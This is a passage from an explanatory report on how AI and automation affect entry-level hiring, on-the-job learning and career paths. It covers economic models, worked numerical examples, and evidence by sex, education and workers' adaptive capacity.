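| Afrouzi and colleagues | Firms ignore their effect on how fast others learn | Skills are useful at other firms | Helps only if it changes how firms use the technology |

(The last column follows from each model's logic. Only Afrouzi and colleagues' result below is a worked-out policy.)

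In the example based on Ide's model, a $9,000 grant or loan would cover the gap between the beginner's pay of $16,000 and the $25,000 she needs. The loan would cost taxpayers less, because she gains enough from the training to repay it.

Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing spending on new tasks, both at the same percentage rate. The rate should be highest when the economy is closest to the trap. They warn against taxing the technology itself, because that would also discourage managers from using it to create work. In practice, the two uses are hard to tell apart. A firm might use one subscription both to match invoices and to plan a new service, and it would have an incentive to report all of that use as planning.

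A subsidy for each junior hired would be simpler to run but could be expensive. Suppose a firm would hire 24 juniors anyway and a grant of $5,000 per junior persuades it to hire 27. The government pays $135,000 for three extra jobs, or $45,000 each. The extra juniors also may not learn anything if software does the tasks they would have learned from.

The right policy also depends on what caused the decline in hiring. If Lambert and Schindler are right that remote work explains most of it, a tax on automation would not address the main cause, but a grant toward the time seniors spend teaching remote juniors could still help. The older argument for subsidizing first jobs is that rival firms benefit from what those jobs reveal about a beginner, and it doesn't depend on AI.

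### Effects further up the career path

The models so far have one junior job and one senior job. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) models many occupations and uses LinkedIn job histories to estimate how much experience in one occupation helps people in another. Young Americans typically move into better-paid and less routine occupations within their first ten years of work. A financial analyst, for instance, may be learning what she needs to become a financial manager.

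Gaur finds that automating one occupation can lead firms to automate more of the occupations it feeds into, plausibly because workers in those occupations become more expensive. If banks automate analysts' work, for example, fewer people learn to be managers, and the remaining managers cost more. Software that was too expensive to replace part of a manager's job may then become worth buying. The financial manager's exposure score would not have predicted this.

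If analysts' pay falls, some graduates will instead start in another job that teaches useful skills, and the smaller supply of analysts will limit the fall in pay. According to Gaur, these choices reduce automation's long-run effect on relative wages and spread the gains more evenly among people with different skills.

This is consistent with Asriyan and colleagues' result. In both models, young people avoid the career that automation has made less attractive. The outcome is better in Gaur's model if their second choice also builds useful experience, and worse in the simpler model because workers learn nothing in the traditional sector. The outcome therefore depends largely on how many other first jobs build useful experience and how many of those AI is also affecting.

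### Faster learning and hiring freezes

A junior who learns twice as fast can replace a senior twice as soon, so a firm might need fewer juniors without ever running short of experienced staff. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, separate this effect from AI that makes people more productive. Let *d*<sub>S</sub> and *d*<sub>J</sub> be the shares of seniors and juniors who leave in each period, and *q* the share of juniors who learn enough to become senior. The number of seniors is stable when new ones replace those who leave, which requires

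juniors per senior = *d*<sub>S</sub>/[(1 − *d*<sub>J</sub>)*q*]

The formula doesn't include productivity. If 60% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave in a decade, and 60% of the juniors who stay learn enough to move up, firms need 0.6/(0.8 × 0.6) = 1.25 juniors for each senior. If AI raises the share who learn enough, *q*, to 80%, the ratio falls to 0.94. The workforce then changes permanently from a pyramid, with more juniors than seniors, to a "diamond" with a narrow base.

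Suppose there are 325 units of work to do, and a senior does two units while a junior does one. At the original learning rate, the work takes 100 seniors and 125 juniors. With faster learning, it takes about 111 seniors and 104 juniors. There are fewer openings for beginners but more experienced workers, so a fall in junior hiring doesn't by itself prove that a shortage of experienced workers is coming.

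Productivity gains don't change the long-run ratio, but the transition can be difficult. The table is based on the original rates and the assumption that AI lets everyone do 30% more while the total amount of work stays the same.

| Decade | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 125 | 1.25 |
| First | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Second | 64 | 122 | 1.91 |
| Third | 84 | 82 | 0.97 |
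| Fourth | 73 | 104 | 1.43 |
| Long run | 77 | 96 | 1.25 |

In the first decade, existing seniors can do most of the work, so firms need only 50 juniors. That leaves too few seniors in the second decade, and hiring jumps. Friebel and colleagues call the people who start out while hiring is low a "lost cohort". Those who come next benefit from the resulting shortage of seniors. Hiring swings this much only because the example assumes fast turnover and fixed demand. With slower turnover, junior hiring would still drop but then recover steadily.

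If experience is worth more at the firm where a worker gained it, outside recruits can't fully replace missing senior workers, and a firm that lacks them loses value. This gives managers some reason to keep hiring through a slump, but not if rivals can easily poach the people they train.

Whether AI raises or lowers *q* is still disputed. Friebel and colleagues cite workplace studies in which inexperienced people gained the most from generative AI and quickly closed part of the gap with the best performers. But people can do a task better with AI without learning to do it themselves. Friebel and colleagues also cite a study by Bastani and co-authors in which students with unrestricted access to AI did better while they had it, then worse than other students in exams without it. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Afrouzi and colleagues, people randomly assigned to use AI also learned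 fewer skills.

If juniors rely on AI so much that they learn less, and *q* falls to 40%, the same 325 units of work would require 157 juniors, and only 84 seniors would be available. Firms would then need to hire more beginners than before, even though AI gives them a reason to hire fewer.

### Which tasks AI takes over

Most of the models that warn of a shortage assume that machines mainly take over junior work. Asriyan and colleagues' result reverses if machines take over senior work instead. Senior pay falls and junior pay rises, so more of a career's earnings come early and the career attracts more people. Output then rises even when the savings from automation are small.

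In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026) compares two jobs he held at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He estimates that AI could do 95% of his junior work there in the 1990s, which was mostly analysis, memos and drafts. It could not replace him as chair two decades later, when he spent his time briefing the president, testifying to Congress and attending meetings. This fits the models well, but Furman attributes the difference to the mix of tasks, not to rank. Some of the council's senior economists also spend most of their time on analysis, so AI threatens them too. Junior staff at the neighboring National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, may be safer than those senior economists.

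In such occupations, a beginner could start with the work that AI can't do. A junior economist might sit in on negotiations from the first month and leave the tables to the software. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches such a path for call centers. A newly hired voice agent would become an escalation specialist, then check the quality of AI conversations, then design them, and finally supervise operations. The beginner would build judgment by correcting the software's answers instead of handling routine calls.

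It is uncertain whether people can learn to correct work they have never done. The Indian paper leaves open whether firms will pay to find out. Hosseini and Lichtinger's study of American job advertisements gives little reason to expect that they will, because it found no sign that senior tasks were moving into junior jobs at firms that adopted AI. But the study covered only about the first two years, and firms may change their software long before they rewrite their job descriptions.

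### Evidence from robots

Asriyan and colleagues tested their theory on industrial robots, which have been around long enough for junior workers to become senior ones. They estimate that robots could do 21% of the tasks in occupations that require little experience and 6% in those that require more. They compared American industries using census data from 1970 onward. An industry counts as more "junior-biased" if its younger workers in 1980 were more likely than their older colleagues to be in jobs that robots could do.

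Among industries with the same overall exposure to robots, employment fell by about 10% more for each standard deviation of junior bias. The average age of workers rose, and pay grew faster from year to year for people who stayed in the industry. The employment result is similar with Webb's patent-based exposure score.

All three findings match the theory, but the first two would also appear if firms needed fewer beginners and stopped hiring them. Steeper pay growth is more specific to the theory, which predicts that earnings move to later in a career. But the industries with many young people in routine manual jobs in 1980 may have differed in other ways, such as how much import competition they faced later. The comparison also doesn't test whether total output fell.

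Robots probably didn't lower long-run output. The model is fitted to the American economy of 1980 and treats people outside the labor force as the traditional sector. With cost savings of 30%, a figure from earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, long-run output rises by 2.6%. It would have risen by about 3.5% if workers had chosen careers by total pay, without discounting later pay, so their preference for earlier pay reduces the possible gain by about a quarter. GDP, which leaves out unpaid work at home, rises by only about half a percentage point.

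The model also predicts that robots pushed an extra 4.5% of people out of the labor force. The share of American men aged 20 to 59 outside the labor force actually rose by 4.6 percentage points between 1980 and 2019. Such a close match is not reassuring, because the model attributes almost all of the increase to robots, while Asriyan and colleagues accept that other forces contributed. They describe the exercise as a rough calculation.

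### What generative AI has not yet shown

Nobody has done the same test for generative AI because it is too early. A clerk who started work at 21 in late 2022 is now about 25, four years younger than Ruth was when she became senior. The measured falls in junior employment are consistent with a future shortage of experienced workers, with faster learning that reduces the need for juniors, and with a temporary hiring freeze.

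Data on job applications could help distinguish these explanations sooner. If young people are avoiding exposed careers because the rewards come too late, applications per opening should fall. If firms are cutting back, applicants should be plentiful and more of them should be rejected. Pay data are less useful because falling junior wages mean different things in different models. Azar and colleagues found that starting pay in exposed office jobs had fallen mostly for juniors, as Asriyan and colleagues' model predicts, but they found no sign of the higher senior pay that the model also predicts.

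The size of the cost savings is also unknown. A chatbot subscription costs very little, but someone has to check the answers, and half a morning of a senior clerk's time may cost nearly as much as the junior the chatbot replaced. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, automation is harmful when it saves this little. Cheaper or more reliable systems could raise the savings above that range within a few years, before most of the juniors firms aren't hiring today would have become senior.

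The most direct test would follow two groups of beginners in the same occupation, one at firms that give routine work to AI and one at firms that don't, and compare how well they do senior work years later. Without that comparison, researchers can count how many people take entry-level jobs but can't tell how much they are learning.

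## Differences by sex, education and savings

Averages across all workers can hide a gain for one group and a loss for another. A claim that AI threatens women more than men, or clerks more than lawyers, may mean that a larger share of the group works in exposed occupations, that its members would have more trouble finding other work, or that their employment has already fallen. Each of these needs its own evidence. Medical secretaries, for instance, do highly exposed work and score badly on a measure of how well they could cope with losing it. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their numbers to grow by 4% by 2034, according to *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (Savage, 2026).

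### Who does exposed work

Young American women are more likely than young men to work in jobs exposed to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, reports results from the team behind the payroll study of young workers. Among people aged 22 to 25, 43.8% of women and 32.4% of men were in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The article describes women as twice as likely to be in such jobs, but by these figures they are about 1.35 times as likely. The International Labour Organization, using a different measure, found that women's jobs were nearly twice as likely as men's to be exposed.

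Among people without a four-year degree, clerical work accounts for much of the difference between women's and men's vulnerability to AI. Adkins (2026) notes in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* that men in this group often drive trucks, build houses or move freight, while women are more likely to be secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. Women are also underrepresented in the new jobs that AI creates, making up 26% of American hires into AI occupations in 2025, according to LinkedIn figures in the same article.

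### Whose employment has changed

*Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), an October 2026 analysis from the Pew Research Center, uses the Current Population Survey to compare average employment in 2017–19 with average employment from January 2023 to June 2026. Pew scored 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 by how much generative AI could do or help with their important tasks. The table shows how employment growth changed with each additional point of exposure.

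| Workers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.3% | +0.2% |
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, no four-year degree | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Four-year degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |

These changes compound. In Pew's model, men's employment falls by 4.9% in the least exposed occupation and rises by 17.8% in the most exposed (0.951 × 1.063<sup>3.5</sup> = 1.178). Women's employment falls by 0.1% in the least exposed occupation and rises by 0.5% in the most exposed. The gap therefore comes from men's employment growing in exposed occupations and shrinking in the least exposed ones, while women's hardly changed at any level of exposure. Men's and women's employment changed by the same percentage at an exposure score of about 0.8, Pew's score for carpenters. Accountants scored 3.09 and software developers 3.10.

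Pew compared men's and women's job growth within the same occupation, according to Fingerlakes1.com's report, *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), so a drop in demand for bookkeepers that affected both sexes equally would not widen the gap. But the method can't show when the change happened. Leaving out 2020–22 removes the worst of the pandemic from the averages, but any permanent change from those years still counts as part of the difference. Pew cautions that the analysis doesn't show AI caused the gap.

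The results by education also need careful interpretation, because more workers now have degrees. Suppose an exposed occupation employs 50 women with degrees and 50 without. If ten of the women without degrees retire and employers replace them with women who have degrees, employment of women without degrees falls by 20%, although nobody lost her job and total employment is the same. This could explain why women's employment fell in both groups without degrees but not overall. It doesn't explain why employment rose among men without degrees, but relatively few of these men do highly exposed work, so a modest number of extra jobs can produce a large percentage increase.

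Clerical work was also shrinking long before ChatGPT. Savage reports that the United States had about 3.5 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2004, nearly 97% of them women, and 2.1 million in 2024. Some of the decline that Pew found among women without degrees may be part of that longer trend.

The payroll data from Stanford and ADP start the comparison in late 2022 and cover only 22–25-year-olds.

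| Workers aged 22–25 | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the most exposed fifth of occupations | 43.8% | 32.4% | +11.4 points |
| Share in the second most exposed fifth | 21.2% | 18.1% | +3.1 points |
| Yearly employment growth, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −2.5% | −2.0 points |
| Yearly employment growth, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | +2.7% | −1.4 points |

Young women do worse than young men even in occupations that AI barely affects. The researchers conclude that the gap is "not noticeably correlated with AI exposure", and that AI-exposed work seems to hurt women more mainly because more women do it.

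The published figures don't support Lichtenberg's further claim that most of the overall gap between the sexes comes from the kinds of jobs women hold. The share of women's jobs in the two most exposed fifths is 14.5 percentage points higher than the share of men's. Women's growth differs by 5.8 points between the most and least exposed fifths. If both of the most exposed fifths did as badly as the very most exposed, and the other three did as well as the least exposed, women's different mix of jobs would lower their growth by 0.145 × 5.8, or about 0.8 points a year. The gap between men and women at the same level of exposure is 1.4 to 2.0 points. If that gap is similar in the middle fifths, the mix of jobs accounts for well under half of the total, and something unrelated to AI exposure accounts for the rest.

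The gap between men and women widens steeply with exposure in Pew's data and hardly at all in the payroll data, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Pew's data include women of all ages, so they could reflect a decline among older secretaries that a study of 22–25-year-olds would miss. They also include changes between 2019 and late 2022, which ChatGPT can't have caused. The payroll data group many occupations into each fifth of exposure, so men and women in the same fifth may be doing quite different work. The payroll result is better evidence about what has happened to young women since ChatGPT's release, at least at companies that use ADP, while Pew's is better evidence that men and women in the same occupation have fared differently.

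Both studies count people in jobs. A woman who keeps her job but misses a promotion because of AI would not change either result.

### Access to AI and credit for using it

Two people in the same job may also benefit differently from the same software. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026), another Pew analysis, found that American men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots, though men use them more often and women are more skeptical of their effects.

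*When AI Met Gender*, a review by Seo and Chung for King's College London, gives several reasons why women use generative AI less than men. Women tend to rate their own ability with it lower and see more risk in it, and unpaid care leaves them less time to learn. The review also reports that women who do use AI are judged less competent for it. If so, encouraging women to use AI more would not be enough to close a gap in promotion, and could hurt some of them.

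A lower opinion of a woman's competence could plausibly slow her promotion. To measure that effect, researchers would need to track promotions among men and women at the same firm who use AI equally often and do equally good work. How much women lose by using AI less also depends on how much workers gain by using it. In the Danish surveys, daily chatbot users had gained no more in pay than other workers by the end of 2024, so lighter use would have cost women there little pay up to that point.

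### Who could cope with losing a job

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to measure how well people in each occupation could manage if they lost their jobs. Their index of *adaptive capacity* covers 356 occupations and 95.9% of American workers. It has four parts:

- **Liquid wealth** is what the typical worker could spend while looking for a job. It excludes homes, businesses and vehicles, and subtracts unsecured debts such as credit card balances.
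- **Transferable skills** measures how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Local job density** is the number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation live.
- **Age** is the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Manning and Aguirre express each part as a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and take a simple average:

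score = (*z*<sub>wealth</sub> + *z*<sub>skills</sub> + *z*<sub>density</sub> − *z*<sub>age</sub>)/4

Manning and Aguirre then rank occupations from 0 to 100, so a capacity of 75 means that an occupation's workers are on average better placed than 75% of American workers. Suppose clerks in one occupation score −0.8 for wealth, −0.6 for skills and −0.2 for density, and their share of older workers is 1.2 standard deviations above average. Their score is (−0.8 − 0.6 − 0.2 − 1.2)/4 = −0.7. If they all moved to a city that scored +1.4 for density, their score would rise to −0.3, even though they would still have little money and few transferable skills. In this formula, a high score on one part can offset low scores on the others, and Manning and Aguirre acknowledge choosing equal weights for simplicity.

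Exposure and capacity rise together, with a correlation of 0.50. The table compares the capacity of the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 37.1 million people, with what we would expect if capacity were unrelated to exposure.

| Adaptive capacity | Highly exposed workers | Expected if unrelated to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 26.5 million | 18.6 million |
| Below the median, but not in the bottom quarter | 4.5 million | 9.3 million |
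| Bottom quarter | 6.1 million | 9.3 million |

Two occupations with the same exposure score can be at opposite ends of the index.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50% | 15 | 157,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
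| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |

About 86% of the 6.1 million US workers who are highly exposed to AI and least able to adapt to losing their jobs are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a Brookings Institution report by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026). Mark Muro, a co-author, told CBS News that this reflects the jobs women do rather than their ability. These workers make up a larger share of employment in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerical staff.

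The 6.1 million figure is sensitive to the cut-off. These people work in ten occupations, and three of those (office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance sales agents) have scores of 22 to 24, just inside the bottom quarter. Those three account for 3.8 million people. A small change in the index could move all three out of the group and leave 2.3 million people in it. Raising the cut-off to 30 would add 1.3 million, most of them receptionists. Manning and colleagues found that the link between exposure and capacity holds under many versions of the index, but they warn that scores for individual occupations are less stable.

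### Why capacity is not a record of successful moves

The index combines characteristics that helped people in earlier studies of job loss, some of which have conflicting findings. Nobody followed the 26.5 million well-placed workers to see whether they could change jobs. Of the index's four parts, liquid wealth has the strongest correlation with AI exposure (0.59), which is a large part of why exposed workers look resilient. Savings help people pay their bills while they search for work, but Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which severance pay worth two months' earnings led people to search for longer without finding noticeably better-paid work. Findings also conflict on whether losing a job hurts graduates more or less than other workers.

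The skills measure is probably too optimistic about occupations that AI affects together. For occupation *i*, it is

*T*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *e*<sub>j</sub>(1 + *g*<sub>j</sub>)*s*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *e*<sub>j</sub>(1 + *g*<sub>j</sub>)

where *e*<sub>j</sub> is employment in occupation *j*, *g*<sub>j</sub> is its projected growth over ten years and *s*<sub>ij</sub> is how similar the two occupations are. An occupation with a million jobs that is likely to shrink by 10% still counts as 900,000 possible jobs, although it may be hiring very few people from outside. The formula also takes no account of how exposed the other occupation is to AI. Manning and colleagues say the index may be most informative when one occupation loses jobs and related ones remain stable.

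Evidence on actual job moves is less reassuring about well-paid workers. Koca estimates that finance and computing are among the hardest fields to leave. In Ahn and Carollo's study, the group whose chance of finding work fell most includes software developers and lawyers. These workers still face a long search, though they may have enough savings to get through it.

The index also leaves out people who don't yet have an occupation. A young woman who can't get hired as a clerk has no score, and the evidence so far is clearer for reduced hiring of people like her than for layoffs of existing staff. A better test would check whether, among people who lost jobs after 2022, those from high-scoring occupations found work sooner and at better pay.

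### Routes to better pay without a degree

Graduates can often start in junior professional jobs, but people without degrees usually have to work their way up to them. Heck and colleagues studied these routes for Brookings and Opportunity@Work, a nonprofit that promotes hiring by skills instead of degrees. They divide occupations into low-paid "Origin" jobs (such as receptionist or cashier), better-paid "Gateway" jobs (such as customer service representative) and even higher-paid "Destination" jobs (such as sales representative).

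The groups are based on wages, the similarity of skills between occupations, and the moves people made. Heck (2026) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Justin Heck* that the analysis covered 130 million job transitions over ten years, estimated from the annual CPS supplement. More than 23 million workers without degrees moved along these routes to better-paid work in that time. About 60 million Americans are in Gateway jobs, and 62% of them don't have a four-year degree.

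About 37 million people without degrees work in Gateway jobs, and nearly 11 million of them, or about 30%, are in highly exposed ones. Six occupations account for almost 8 million of the 11 million. Nearly half of the routes from Gateway to Destination jobs are also highly exposed. Some Destination jobs are precarious too. Heck and colleagues list payroll clerk as a Destination job, but it has among the lowest adaptive capacity of any highly exposed occupation. A receptionist who worked her way up to payroll could find her new job no safer than the old one.

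Heck says AI could damage these routes if firms employ fewer people in Gateway jobs, or if workers learn less in them. A customer service representative learns to calm angry customers by dealing with them. If she mostly supervises software that answers the calls, she may not gain the skills that used to qualify representatives for jobs in sales or human resources. Heck argues that this loss would be hard to notice, because she might discover it only years later, when she applies for a better job.

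This concern is reasonable, but the study doesn't measure it. Its exposure scores, which are based partly on how people use Claude, don't distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them, so an exposed route may become easier to follow. Heck and colleagues note that AI could make it easier to move between jobs by helping people learn. The job moves in the study took place from 2015 to 2024, mostly before generative AI was widely used. The closest evidence of actual change comes from the household survey, in which employment fell more among young people without degrees than among young graduates, largely in office and customer service work.

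### The case that AI opens skilled jobs

If AI makes difficult work easier, people without much training may be able to do jobs that were once closed to them. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, built a model in which this effect outweighs the others. They distinguish three things AI can do to a task: automate it, make everyone faster at it, or reduce the skill it requires, which they call *simplification*. In the model, a worker's output on a task that people still do is

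*y* = *ℓ* × γ × *f*(*h*, *r*)

where *ℓ* is the share of time she spends on it, γ is how productive people are at the task in general, and *f* depends on how well her skills *h* match the task's requirements *r*. Making everyone faster raises γ, and simplification lowers *r*.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a worker produces 100 units if her skill is at least what the task requires, and 10 fewer for each point she falls short. If the task requires a skill of 8, an accountant with a skill of 9 produces 100 units and a clerk with a skill of 5 produces 70.

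| | Accountant | Clerk | Clerk's output relative to the accountant's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| AI makes everyone 20% faster | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| AI lowers the requirement from 8 to 6 | 100 | 90 | 90% |

AI helps a clerk compete for an accountant's job only when it makes the tasks simpler. Althoff and Reichardt used a survey that has followed Americans since 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay and how people build those skills. They used language models to rate what AI could do to each task. In their model, people change occupation, learn on the job and affect one another's wages.

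In the model's moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%. Lower-skilled workers gain 15–45% or more of their lifetime earnings, according to a news summary from Stanford (2026). Including the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for lower-skilled workers, reduces the equalizing effect but doesn't eliminate it.

These are projections, and they depend on employers letting less qualified people do the work. If a firm still requires a degree for the accountant's job, the clerk's better output won't help her get it. In a November 2025 version of their paper, Althoff and Reichardt checked the model against early data and found that occupations the model predicted would benefit had been taking a growing share of total wages since ChatGPT's release. This partly supports the predicted shifts between occupations, but it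 doesn't show that people with less training were getting into better jobs.

Easier entry can also lower pay for people already in the occupation, as seems to have happened to inventory clerks. In a separate paper on wages, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) describe this as a race between rising productivity, which raises pay, and falling scarcity, which lowers it as more people become able to do the work. Suppose AI lets each accountant produce 20% more, but competition from newly qualified accountants lowers the price of their work by 25%. An accountant who trained for years then earns 10% less (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90), though a clerk who moves into accounting may still earn more than before.

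The Financial Times' *Will AI make it harder for non-graduates to climb the jobs ladder?* presents optimistic and pessimistic cases and leans toward the pessimistic one for the near future. The heaviest users of AI so far are well-educated and already well-paid people, and early evidence from software suggests that AI raises demand for the most experienced developers. Software may be unusual, since few people without training ever competed for those jobs. The article also notes that computers had already removed many middle-level office jobs, yet some career routes through them survived.

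Pew's results partly fit both accounts. Employment grew among men without degrees in exposed occupations, which is consistent with simplification, but fell among women without degrees, as would be expected if Gateway jobs were being lost. To tell which effect is stronger, researchers would need to follow receptionists and cashiers from before their employers adopted AI and see how many reached better-paid occupations.

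### Race and lower-income countries

Most of the evidence on race is about who works in jobs exposed to AI. An earlier Pew Research Center analysis of 2022 data, *Exposure of workers to AI*, found that 19% of American workers were in the most exposed jobs and 23% in the least exposed. Scripps News' *New study shows who is more at risk for AI job displacement* reports that Asian Americans were among the most exposed, along with women, graduates and highly paid workers. Pew counted tasks that AI might help with as well as those it might replace, so exposure is not the same as the displacement risk described in the headline.

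Those figures describe the jobs people held before ChatGPT had any effect, so they can't show whose careers AI has changed. The adaptive capacity index can't show this either, because it gives everyone in an occupation the same score. If Black secretaries have less savings than white secretaries, the index will overstate how well Black secretaries could cope.

For lower-income countries, Cazzaniga and colleagues' comparison of Britain and Brazil projects how AI could affect careers in Brazil but doesn't measure any effect so far.

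Lower wages may slow automation in such countries. Software that cost 50 cents per invoice would be cheaper than Ruth, who cost $1.50 per invoice, but more expensive than a clerk who works at the same speed for $4 an hour, or 20 cents per invoice. Call centers that serve foreign companies may have less time before automation than local offices paying the same wages, because their clients are more likely to already have the software and staff who know how to run it.
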